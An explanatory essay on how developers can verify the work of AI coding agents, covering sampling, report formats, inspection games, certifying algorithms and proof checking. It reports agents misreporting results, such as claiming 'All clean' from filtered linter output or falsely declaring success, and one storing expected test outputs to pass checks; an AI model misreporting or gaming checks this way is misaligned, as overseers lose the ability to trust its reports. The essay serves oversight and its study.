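Some checks are easy enough to run on every fact. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, checked its own data at two levels. Its claims about software cited exact lines of code, in 3,547 references. The first check looked up every reference and found that 3,306 led to a real line, while 102 named a file path that did not exist. The second check compared 538 "load-bearing" entries, which supported a main number, a proposed pattern or a printed table, with the original code or paper. The survey's own notes did not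 count as evidence. An entry stating that a system lacked a feature passed only if it came with a record of an exhaustive search for it.

### Spot-checks that passed while data went missing

*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* shows why a sample is not enough to confirm that an agent copied every bookmarked address into a new table. A developer had an agent collect bookmarks from a folder of notes into one table and delete 474 of the files. The agent's report was thorough and convincing, but the developer still counted the deletions, opened four files that the agent had kept, and compared about eight rows of the table with the original notes, and everything matched.

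Later that night, a separately written program found that the agent's conversion had taken only the first link from each note. Ninety notes contained more than one link, and recovering the missed links added 196 rows to the original 723. The developer could repair the loss because the project's history still held the deleted files.

The eight rows all came from notes with a single link, which the faulty conversion handled correctly, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed the error. The developer had also drawn the sample from the finished table, so it could not include any missing links. If the 723 rows came from 723 notes, a random sample of eight notes would have had about a two-in-three chance of including at least one with more than one link. Sampling the notes would therefore have helped a lot, but proving that nothing was missing required comparing all the links.

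PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives an auditing example of the same problem. Confirming the debts a company has recorded cannot reveal debts it failed to record. An auditor could confirm every entry in the books and still miss them, because a larger sample doesn't help when the procedure can't detect the error.

Comparing totals is another weak check. The developer later built a small exercise with fictional notes, in which one faulty result has a wrong link but the right number of rows, distinct links and retained notes, so comparing totals would miss the error. In the shop's case, two tables can both have 12,000 rows and contain different addresses, so checking the copy means matching each old address with its new one.

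A report can also omit the critical fact. On the same night, the developer had eight agents convert eight repositories, and all of them reported success. But none had updated the shared tracking document with all eight results, because each was trying not to interfere with the others' work. Checking the claims in the eight reports would not have exposed this. The list of critical facts therefore has to come from the decision ("what must be true before we delete this?"), and the report is only one place to look for answers.

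### Reports that carry their evidence

To help reviewers with the claims that are in a report, Yang and colleagues turn their four categories of false claim into questions:

| Type of error | Question before accepting the claim | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | Which required outcomes and conditions has the agent established? | The required work, the conditions it tested and the checks still to be made |
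| Misreported observations | What action, number or verdict does the record show? | The full list or the complete output of the check |
| Misattributed evidence | Does the evidence belong to this source, component and version? | The origin of the information, the commit and its destination, and the version that is running |
| Faulty technical explanations | What supports this rule or cause? | The relevant code or output, and tests that separate the possible causes |

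These questions take time to answer if the reviewer has to search a long log. Yang and colleagues therefore propose that a claim that a task is complete or that the software works should include the version it refers to, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unchecked.

In one reported case, an agent ran the linter Biome but kept only the lines of output that contained the word "Checked". The remaining line was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported, "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same summary alongside error messages. If the agent had quoted the line next to its claim, a reader could have seen that the line confirmed only that the check had run.

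The plugin that started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in program is another example. A report in the proposed form would give that result, name the stand-in, and say that nobody had yet tested startup in the real program. The developer would then know what to check next. Yang and colleagues suggest the same format for handoff notes, with pending checks listed separately from established results. They have not tested whether such reports lead to better decisions.

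A harness can prevent a report on one version of the code from passing as a report on another. *LoopSkill* (2026) describes one that separately hashes each evidence file, the complete set of changes and the report. It accepts a result only if the identities of the task, changes and report match. As *LoopSkill* points out, a match does not establish that the change fixes the problem. A developer therefore still has to read the evidence for the critical claims.

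### Why checks should be hard to predict

The calculations so far treat false claims as accidents. If the worker can gain from breaking a rule, the choice of checks also affects what the worker does. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who benefits from violations.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) includes a simple version of the game in which a violation brings a gain *g*, and an inspection at that moment imposes a penalty *L*. If inspections happen with probability *y*, a violation has an average payoff of *g* − *yL*, which is negative once *y* exceeds *g*/*L*. If the penalty is ten times the gain, inspecting slightly more than one case in ten at random is enough.

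Neither side can settle on a fixed choice in this game. If the inspector always inspects, nobody breaks the rule and the inspections waste money. If the inspector then stops, breaking the rule becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium, both sides act at random, and the inspector inspects with probability *g*/*L*. The violation rate depends only on the inspector's cost and reward, so a harsher penalty reduces inspections but not violations.

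An inspector can escape this by committing to a random schedule in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods. Suppose there is one inspection for two periods, and the penalty equals the gain. An inspector who always checks the same period leaves the other free for violations. The best plan is to inspect the first period with probability one third. If the inspector credibly commits to this plan, the other side breaks the rule only after seeing that the inspector has used the inspection. A harness can easily make such a commitment because it is a program. It can also avoid running out of inspections by giving each claim an independent chance of being checked.

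Air pollution monitoring in the United States shows what can happen when checks follow a predictable schedule. Some official monitors run only every third or sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the calendar. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data and found significantly worse air on days when monitors on the six-day schedule were off. The difference came from a brief drop in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city risked violating the standards.

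The agency's inspector general later found a similar pattern. EPA OIG's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that fine-particle pollution was on average about 9% higher when monitors on a three-day schedule were off, and about 4% higher when daily monitors were offline. The analysis does not prove malicious behaviour at any particular site, but the inspector general recommended restricting access to the calendar, and the EPA agreed.

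The comparison with coding agents is imperfect. Many false completion claims are mistakes, and a penalty cannot deter a mistake the agent has not noticed. A penalty also has to reach the model, most plausibly through training. If a false "done" earns extra reward in training but loses ten times that amount when a check exposes it, the inspection game suggests that expensive checks on a random fraction of reports could be enough to deter false claims. Whether trained models would respond this way is an empirical question.

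Even without deterrence, unpredictability also makes it harder for an agent to fit its work to the checks, as the fake compiler did when it stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. A developer can therefore check all the critical facts every time and add a few random ones from the rest of the report. The shop doesn't need to hide that it will compare the two address tables in full, because the only way to pass that comparison is to copy the addresses.

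### A spot-check with a proven error bound

In a few cases, a handful of random checks can bring you close to certainty. The best-known example is a test that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. It checks whether multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (square tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, gives a third matrix, *C*. Recalculating the product by the textbook method takes *n*³ multiplications, or a billion when *n* is 1,000.

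Freivalds' test instead picks a random vector *r*, a column of zeros and ones. It calculates *Br*, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, then checks whether the last two match. Each of these three products multiplies a matrix by a vector, so the test needs about 3*n*² multiplications, or three million for *n* = 1,000. The results always match if *C* is right, and match with probability at most 1/2 if it is wrong. Each repetition uses a new random vector, so a wrong *C* passes *k* trials with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty trials reduce the risk of accepting a wrong *C* to less than one in a million and take only about 60 million multiplications.

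To see where the 1/2 comes from, let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one nonzero entry, say *d* in row *i* and column *j*. Row *i* of *Dr* is then *d* × *r*ⱼ plus terms that do not involve *r*ⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of *r*ⱼ makes the total zero. Since *r*ⱼ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the test misses the error at most half the time.

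For example, the correct product of two small matrices has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but someone claims that the last number is 51. Multiplying by the vector (1, 0) leaves out the second column, so the check misses the error. Multiplying by (0, 1) gives a last entry of 50 from the original matrices and 51 from the claimed product. Two of the four possible vectors of 0s and 1s expose the mistake.

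If a matrix with a million entries contains one mistake, a spot-check that recalculates 20 random entries has a 20 in a million chance of finding it. Freivalds' test is far more likely to find it because each random vector combines about half the columns, so an error anywhere has a good chance of changing the result.

A work report has no such structure. Its claims concern different things, and no calculation combines them into a single check that would probably fail if any one of them were false. The test results and file count in a report can be accurate while the production site is still running the old version, so checking them doesn't show whether the site was updated. The claim "the checkout works" also has no exact definition, whereas the matrices *A* and *B* determine exactly what *C* should be.

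Some individual claims can be checked more completely. For example, comparing a file's hash with the hash of a trusted original covers every byte at once, though newly written code usually has no such original.

The bound also depends on choosing the vector after *C* is fixed, so Freivalds' test is another check that loses its value when it is predictable. If a program could predict that the vector would be (1, 0), it could put any values in the second column without affecting the test's result.

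### What developers choose to inspect

Developers say they want to be consulted about critical decisions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 65% wanted the agent to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

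Developers' checks are less systematic in practice. In the larger survey, 63% compared the agent's output with the requirements and 56% inspected the diffs, but only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, but 61% of this group often approved at least one type of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without looking closely. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that may be due to chance. Reviewing the code cannot make up for approving such actions without a close look, because the code may show no trace of them.

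Wu and colleagues also found that people who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review. So did people who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). These are correlations between survey answers from volunteers, but they suggest that knowing about a risk is not enough to direct attention to it.

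Some of the developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues spot-checked the agent's work by eye. One looked over the functions' names and inputs and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another checked that the agent's analysis had not missed important files. But several trusted the agent more in areas they did not know, because they had no way to judge its work, so they checked least where they were least likely to notice a mistake without checking. One participant gave two agents the same prompt and was reassured when they agreed, though both could have made the same mistake.

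Choosing the right question is difficult even for people who try. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In the failed cases with a confidence rating, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

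In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the supplied checks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as running the provided example again. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed this, but testing a cancelled charge would not. Across all the tasks, 35 cases produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of them the participant did not see what it meant.

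After participants saw their first-round results, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks in 91% of cases, compared with 92% before, but more of the checks addressed a relevant risk. Practice or differences between the tasks may explain part of the improvement.

### When most checks pass

A person who checks a reliable agent may stop looking closely after a run of correct results. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of this within a single session. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

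Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate is not a problem in itself. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

The website Hyrax reports a test by Anthropic in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, and approving a command is a different task from checking a work report. Still, the drop in people's block rate is a good reason not to give one person a long series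 of checks that nearly always pass.

Programs can run the quick, frequent checks that would tire people, such as comparing hashes, which leaves people time for the few critical facts that need judgement. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans leave more room for disagreement than single commands do, but the difference suggests that people can still be demanding when the question is worth their attention.

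## Whether difficulty in verifying is a sign of poor design

The checks described so far examine an agent's work as it is. A team can also change the work so that it needs less examination, and Husain (2026) argues in *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell* that teams should do this first. Husain advises companies on evals (systematic tests of an AI product's output), and the objection he hears most often is that a product is too hard to evaluate. He calls this a "smell", a programmers' word for a surface sign that something deeper may be wrong.

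His argument rests on three claims:

- If the people who build a product cannot check its output, its users usually cannot either.
- Much of the difficulty comes from the form of the output, such as an answer without its sources.
- A better design can remove much of the difficulty.

Husain presents these as tendencies. A single good counterexample would refute the stronger claim that hard-to-verify work always indicates a badly designed system. The difference matters to teams that use coding agents because it affects whether they should redesign their software or add more review.

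### A bare number and a fifty-page report

One of Husain's examples is a data agent inside a company. An employee asks for last quarter's net revenue from a product, and the agent finds the data, runs some queries and replies with a number. The employee can check the number only by redoing the work.

In Husain's redesign, the reply also shows the agent's sources, its assumptions and any problems it found. A notebook behind the reply contains the queries and their results, a breakdown of the total, and a list of what the agent could not verify. Net revenue, for example, may or may not include returned goods, and a finance employee who sees the definition the agent used can spot a wrong one in seconds.

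The extra material makes many errors easier to find, but it does not prove that the number is correct. A breakdown by region can look plausible even if every figure comes from an outdated table. The query results also have to come from the database, not from text the model generated.

The other example is a tool that reads an injured worker's medical records and writes an expert opinion, often fifty pages or more. The doctor is accountable for the opinion, and confirming it can take as long as writing it. Husain concedes that such a document is hard to verify, so he advised the founder to build a research assistant instead. It extracts the relevant facts, links each one to its page in the records, and points out where two examinations conflict. The tool assembles the report only after the doctor has checked the facts and resolved the contradictions.

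Part of this redesign's saving in verification comes from delegating less, since the doctor now makes judgements that the first version left to the tool. Following the links also cannot reveal a fact that the tool overlooked, just as checking rows of the finished table could not reveal the developer's lost bookmarks.

Both redesigns are sketches from consulting work, not experiments. Husain gives no figures for how long users took or how many errors they caught before and after. The sketches show that a product can be hard to verify for avoidable reasons, but not how often this happens.

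### When users can check what builders cannot

Users do not always share the builders' difficulty in verifying software. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes building a social app for live music with a coding agent. After the agent redesigned the festival pages, 543 tests passed, none failed, and the screenshots looked fine. But on the live site, the main image was a black rectangle and the cards on the index page did not respond to clicks, which anyone who tapped the page once would have noticed.

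The builder's automated checks had missed something that any user could see. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives a similar example. Writing the code behind a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but a layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. (This covers only what the layperson can see, so the site could still be leaking passwords.)

Builders also sometimes have better ways to check than users do. Wei points out that preparation can make verification much easier. If someone has already solved a set of problems, checking a new solution to one of them takes seconds. A company can test its data agent on questions its analysts have already answered, but an employee with a new question has no known answer to compare against.

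A user needs to know whether one answer is right, while a builder needs to know how often thousands of answers will be right, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Builders who find the output hard to verify therefore have reason to find out how users check it, but they can't conclude that users are unable to.

### Code that is hard to test

Programmers made a similar argument about tests long before AI agents. *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (Michael Feathers, 2004) and *Growing Object-Oriented Software, Guided by Tests* (Steve Freeman and Nat Pryce, 2009) both connect difficulty in testing with problems in the structure of the code. If a programmer cannot test the $500 refund rule without starting a payment service and filling a customer database, the rule is probably mixed in with the code that uses both. Moving it into a small function that takes an amount and an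 employee's role makes it easy to test, and easier to find, change and reuse.

Stuart's *How testability can help* defends testability as a tangible stand-in for qualities that are harder to recognise, such as whether a program is made of parts that work separately. A test uses code outside the program it was written for, so the first attempt to test a function will reveal if it works only inside that program.

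In *Test-induced design damage* (2014), David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Rails, accepts that difficulty in testing sometimes points to a design problem but denies that it always does. He warns that programmers can make clear code worse when they change it to be easier to test.

Hansson's example comes from a talk by the programmer Jim Weirich. In a Rails application, a controller receives a user's request and coordinates the response, usually by reading the database directly. Weirich restructured a controller so that tests could run it quickly without the database. The controller then reached the data through an additional layer, and its main action moved into a separate object that had to call back into the controller. This made the tests faster, but Hansson thinks it made the code worse, because a reader had to follow more pieces to understand the same behaviour.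 He would leave the controller alone and test it together with the database.

In his reply, *Design Damage* (Clean Coder Blog, 2014), Robert Martin found the original code in the same example tightly interwoven. He also quotes Weirich's own explanation that what Rails provides by default is "not good for growth" as applications get larger. If so, the extra layers were not only for the tests. They could be worth having in a large application and wasteful in a small one, even though the controller would be equally hard to test in both. Shore (2014) takes a middle position in *How Does TDD Affect Design?*, arguing that writing tests makes some design problems more obvious but does not force anyone to solve them well.

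Hansson objects to the demand that programmers be able to test every part in isolation, and he recommends testing larger parts together instead. His argument shows that making one kind of check easier can make another harder. Extra layers speed up the tests but slow down a person who reviews the code by reading it, and a team that relies on coding agents needs both tests and human review.

### Programs that prove their answers

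The best technical support for Husain's claim about the form of the output comes from work on algorithms. In 1991 the developers of LEDA, a library of algorithms, added a program that tests whether a network of points and lines can be drawn without any lines crossing. Two years later, a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who led the project, took some days to find the bug. They concluded that a program should give its users a proof they can easily check along with its yes or no answer.

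*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) develops this into a theory. For an input *x*, a certifying algorithm returns an output *y* and a certificate *w*. A simple checker reads all three and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*, so the user does not have to trust the program that produced *y*.

Suppose the online shop runs five services, A to E, on two servers, and some pairs cannot share a server. The conflicts are A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A. Can the shop divide the services between the two servers? Mathematicians would draw the services as points and the conflicts as lines. This makes a graph, and the graph is two-colourable if each point can get one of two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A certifying program can answer the question like this:

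1. Colour A red.
2. Colour A's neighbours, B and E, green, and record that they got their colour from A.
3. Colour C red because of B, and D red because of E.
4. Go through all the conflicts. C and D conflict, but both are red.
5. Trace the colours back from C through B to A, and from D through E to A. Together with the conflict C–D, these paths form the loop A–B–C–D–E–A.

The program returns "no" with the loop as its certificate. The checker confirms that every conflict in the loop is on the shop's original list, that the loop closes, and that it contains an odd number of conflicts. These checks prove the answer because services around the loop have to alternate between the servers, and after five steps A would have to be on both.

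If the shop removes the conflict between E and A, the program answers "yes" and returns a colouring that puts A, C and E on one server and B and D on the other. The checker only has to confirm that no remaining conflict is between two services on the same server. The user needs to know why an odd loop makes the division impossible, but not why every impossible case contains one.

McConnell and colleagues show that, without the certificate, nobody can check an answer from a limited set of possible answers in substantially less time than it takes to compute it. Their argument is that anyone with a fast checker for bare answers could give it "yes" and then "no", see which one it accepted, and solve the problem without the original program. The difficulty here comes entirely from the form of the output, and adding the certificate removes it.

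The checkers in LEDA are much shorter than the programs they check. The program for crossing-free drawings has about 900 lines, and its checkers have 130. The program that pairs up as many points in a network as possible has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. Writing a checker also forces programmers to define the problem exactly. Mehlhorn and Näher discovered by doing so that some of their specifications contained hidden assumptions. One algorithm worked only if every point in the network had at least one line.

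More output does not necessarily make a better certificate. A program could return a complete record of its computation, and a checker could confirm that the record is genuine. But to conclude that the answer is right, the user would still have to prove the program correct, which the certificate was supposed to make unnecessary. A coding agent's trajectory has the same weakness, since the log can be complete even when the repair is badly designed.

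Producing certificates can also make an algorithm much slower. The test for crossing-free drawings takes two to ten times as long when it also produces a certificate. For some problems, the best certifying algorithm that McConnell and colleagues knew had an even larger slowdown over the ordinary one, and the gap grew with the size of the input.

All these problems have exact definitions, unlike most software requirements. Coding agents can still supply certificates for narrow claims, such as a crashing input that proves a bug exists, but nobody knows what a certificate for a broad claim like "the checkout works" would look like.

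### Seventeen million lines and a small checker

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. A machine-drafted prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he instead published about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

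Claude's result is close to an ideal case of work designed to be verifiable. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the logic using basic axioms. This check does not depend on how Claude found the argument or whether anyone understands it. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them.

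The checking was quick for such a long proof. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran two independent checkers, which accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and just over three minutes. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people compiled the code separately and obtained the same proof file. The final checks used that file instead of the source code so that malicious instructions in the source could not interfere with them. The day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed that the proof was correct.

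Lean's kernel can confirm that the proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. But as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out, it cannot confirm that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. If a definition were subtly wrong, the kernel would accept a valid proof of a different statement. Someone could also add the hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. People therefore had to check the statement and its assumptions. Sutherland found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

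A trusted reference made the statement much easier to check. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, wrote a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They published it more than a year before the proof, which refers to the library's statement. The success condition was therefore in place before the work began, as in a good state check.

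Getting a statement right can be harder than checking its proof. In the Lean community's chat archive (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls a project in which volunteers formalised about eight pages of proof in six months, then spent more than a year on the remaining ten lines. Those lines connected the proof to the original theorem and relied on concepts that Lean's library did not yet contain. Buzzard has long opposed trusting AI to define such concepts.

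Most software has no agreed specification to prove it correct against. Writing an exact specification of a whole online shop could take as long as building it, and the specification could contain mistakes. A team can still specify the parts where errors matter most. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud division did this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers wrote a simple working model in Lean, proved security properties of the model, and compared its results with those of the real code on the same inputs. The proofs apply to the model, and the comparison shows whether the real code matches it only on the inputs the engineers tried.

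Verifying a proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone fully understands it. Alpöge acknowledged that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. The mathematician James Maynard, in TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*, observes that establishing a theorem does not explain why it is true. Mathematicians can wait for the explanation, but a company with a program that meets its specification and that no one can understand will have a problem as soon as the specification changes.

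### Limits in principle

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that checking work is not always easier than doing it. Certificates and proof checkers can give the opposite impression. Wentworth suggests that people get it from problems such as equations and passwords, whose solutions happen to be easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, since a program that does nothing is enough. But no algorithm can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program stops, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

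Rice's theorem extends this limit to nearly everything a developer might want to know about what a program computes. If some programs' results have a property and others' do not, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its results have that property.

If an algorithm could decide whether any given program calculates the online shop's delivery charges correctly, it could also decide whether any program P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. Given P, a programmer could write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then calculates the charges with code known to be right. The new program works if P stops, and otherwise never reaches the calculation, so deciding whether it works would also decide whether P stops.

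These results concern arbitrary programs, which a developer does not have to accept. One commenter on Wentworth's post says he would send back a program if he could not tell whether it stops. A loop that repeats exactly 100 times is easy to judge, and most business software needs nothing more complicated. Another commenter gives the example of websites that let users format their comments in Markdown, a simple notation, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary web code is harmless. This lets the websites avoid the general problem, which remains unsolvable.

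Another example from the discussion is a number that is the product of two large primes. Anyone can make one by multiplying two primes, but someone who receives only the product may find it extremely hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the sender includes the primes, the recipient can quickly check that both are prime and that they multiply to the number. A sender who gives only the product leaves out evidence they already have, much as Husain's data agent left out its queries.

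Some answers, however, may have no usable certificate. If the shop buys a third server, a proposed division of its services is still easy to check. A "no", meaning that no valid division exists, sometimes has a short proof, for example when four services all conflict with each other. But nobody knows a type of certificate that stays reasonably short for every impossible case. If one existed, NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, would equal coNP, the class in which every "no" does. Most researchers believe the two classes are different.

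McConnell and colleagues also describe a task that has no certifying algorithm, even if certificates can be long. The task is to run a given program and return its result, provided that the program stops. An ordinary implementation just runs the program, so it never finishes if the program never stops. A certifying algorithm would always have to finish with a valid certificate, which would require solving the halting problem.

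They also prove a more encouraging result. Any deterministic program that accepts every input can supply certificates with little loss of speed, if someone has a formal proof that the program is correct. The certificate consists of the program, the proof and a record of the run. They admit that this is impractical, since the main reason programmers want certificates is that they have no such proof.

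Wentworth is therefore right that verification is not always easier than generation, but this weakens Husain's argument less than it seems to. The argument depends only on the claim that the same job often has another solution, or another form of output, that is easier to check. The product of two primes fits that claim, though the three-server problem is an exception.

### Concurrency, security, usability and maintenance

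Theoretical limits rarely matter to a developer reviewing a delivery rule. In practice, a requirement is harder to verify when it covers a vast number of situations or depends on people or the future.

Concurrency means that several parts of a program run at the same time, so the result can depend on their timing. Suppose the shop has one coat left and two customers order it. For each order, the program reads the stock, records the sale and then sets the stock to zero. The steps of the two orders can interleave in 20 ways, and the shop sells the coat twice in all but the two where one order finishes before the other begins. The bug may still go unnoticed for months, because customers rarely order within the same few milliseconds. With 20 steps for each order, there are about 138 billion possible interleavings, far too many to test.

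Much of this difficulty is avoidable. The programmer can use a single database command that lowers the stock only if it is above zero, and record a sale only if the command succeeds. The database runs each command as one indivisible step, so two commands can only run one after the other, and either order is safe. For the faults that remain, *Agentics* recommends fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of random inputs. Its author, Clifford, co-founded Nori, a company that sells AI tools. He saved the random seeds and the state of the system at each failure so that he could reproduce it. With a coding agent's help, adding this and writing down the rules the system must always obey took about two extra hours. This makes failures much easier to investigate, but a night of fuzzing without failures does not prove that none are possible.

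Security is harder because an attacker chooses the situation, so the developer has to protect every part of the program while the attacker needs only one weakness. A commenter on Wentworth's post replies that a correct claim about a weakness is usually easy to verify, since someone can demonstrate the attack. That is a good reason to have AI models search for weaknesses. But as another participant objects, finding and fixing weaknesses never establishes that the code is safe. Design can reduce the area that needs defending, as Markdown does, but can't eliminate it.

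Meiklejohn added 52 automated guardrails in two weeks, each in response to a specific mistake by the agent. In about half of the failures he recorded (11 of 22 in the first week and 16 of 34 in the second), the agent still claimed that something worked when he found that it didn't. These are one developer's notes on his own project, and they don't show how much work the agent did each week.

Some of his problems needed a different automated check rather than human review. For example, a program can click on a card and test whether anything happens. Husain mentions that the coding agents Cursor and Devin record short videos of their changes to an interface, so the developer doesn't have to reproduce them. But a video of a page can't show whether visitors find it confusing.

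Maintainability depends on changes that nobody has requested yet. Wei similarly points out that anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but establishing whether it is healthy would take years. A team can look for early signs of trouble by, for instance, giving several typical changes to an agent that has never seen the code and measuring how often it succeeds. A low success rate would be a useful warning, but next year's requests may be quite different from today's.

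### How to recognise avoidable difficulty

A team can find out whether a difficulty comes from the design or the task by asking whether a specific change would make checking easier without changing the requirement. The table shows five such changes for the online shop.

| Possible change | Example | What remains to be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | The agent submits the new delivery rule separately from its reorganisation of the checkout code | Faults that appear only when the two are combined |
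| Visible state | A page shows which version of the shop is running | Whether that version is right |
| Dry run | The clean-up program lists the addresses it would delete but deletes nothing | Anything that changes before the real run |
| Reversible steps | The shop renames the old address table and deletes it a month later | Harm that nobody notices within the month |
| Trusted reference | The old and new delivery rules both run on last month's orders, and a person reviews only the differences | Mistakes that both rules share, and baskets that nobody ordered |

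Unlike the others, reversible steps reduce the damage a fault can do rather than make it easier to see, so the team can check less beforehand and learn more from real use. After the festival pages failed, Meiklejohn reverted the change and had the agent rebuild it behind a switch that could turn it off.

Several of these changes can work together. Another product in Husain's essay writes lesson plans for physical education teachers. In his redesign, the tool starts from a plan that schools already use and shows what it changed and why. The teacher then reviews a few edits to a trusted plan instead of judging a whole new one.

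If at least one of the changes would help, the difficulty is partly avoidable, but avoiding it may not be worth the cost. A redesign pays for itself if

N × (c₁ − c₂) > k

where *N* is the number of future checks, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of a check before and after the redesign, and *k* is the cost of building and maintaining it. Suppose the comparison of old and new delivery rules takes 16 hours to build and saves half an hour per check. It pays for itself after 32 checks, so it would make sense for a shop that changes its prices every week but not for one that changes them once a year. The extra complexity that Hansson warns about belongs in *k*. Clifford argues that coding agents have made verification tools much cheaper to build, which would make more redesigns worthwhile than before.

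The requirement has to stay the same because a team can always make verification easier by checking something simpler. "The returns page loads within two seconds" is easy to test, but passing that test doesn't show that customers can work out how to return a coat.

The difficulty with the missing database tables described at the beginning was clearly avoidable, because the setup routine could have reported an error instead of silently discarding its instructions. The difficulty with the two orders for one coat was only partly avoidable, because a better design removes that fault but not every timing fault. For a confusing returns page, smaller changes and a switch to turn them off would make it easier to try versions on real customers, but someone would still have to observe those customers.

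When work remains hard to verify but is easy to produce, Clifford advises the developer to take part in every step and understand the result as it takes shape. When the work is also hard to produce, he warns against running an agent again and again in the hope that one attempt will be right, because the developer still has to recognise the right one.

### How much of the thesis survives

A well-designed system can still be hard to verify if its work involves problems that have no certificate, problems that have no known short certificate, or requirements that depend on people's reactions or future events. Difficulty with one method of checking is even weaker evidence of poor design, since another method may be easy. Hansson's controllers, for example, were hard to test alone but easy to test together with the database.

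Husain's more cautious version holds up much better. Two-colouring is a proven case of a program that is hard to check only because it returns too little, and the discarded setup instructions are an everyday example. Nobody has measured how much of the difficulty in ordinary software work is avoidable, so the evidence doesn't support a claim stronger than "often".

Even so, it makes sense to look for a design fault before adding reviewers, because a reviewer costs money with every change, while a redesign may be needed only once. A team that calls its software hard to verify should be able to name the design changes it considered and explain why none would help.
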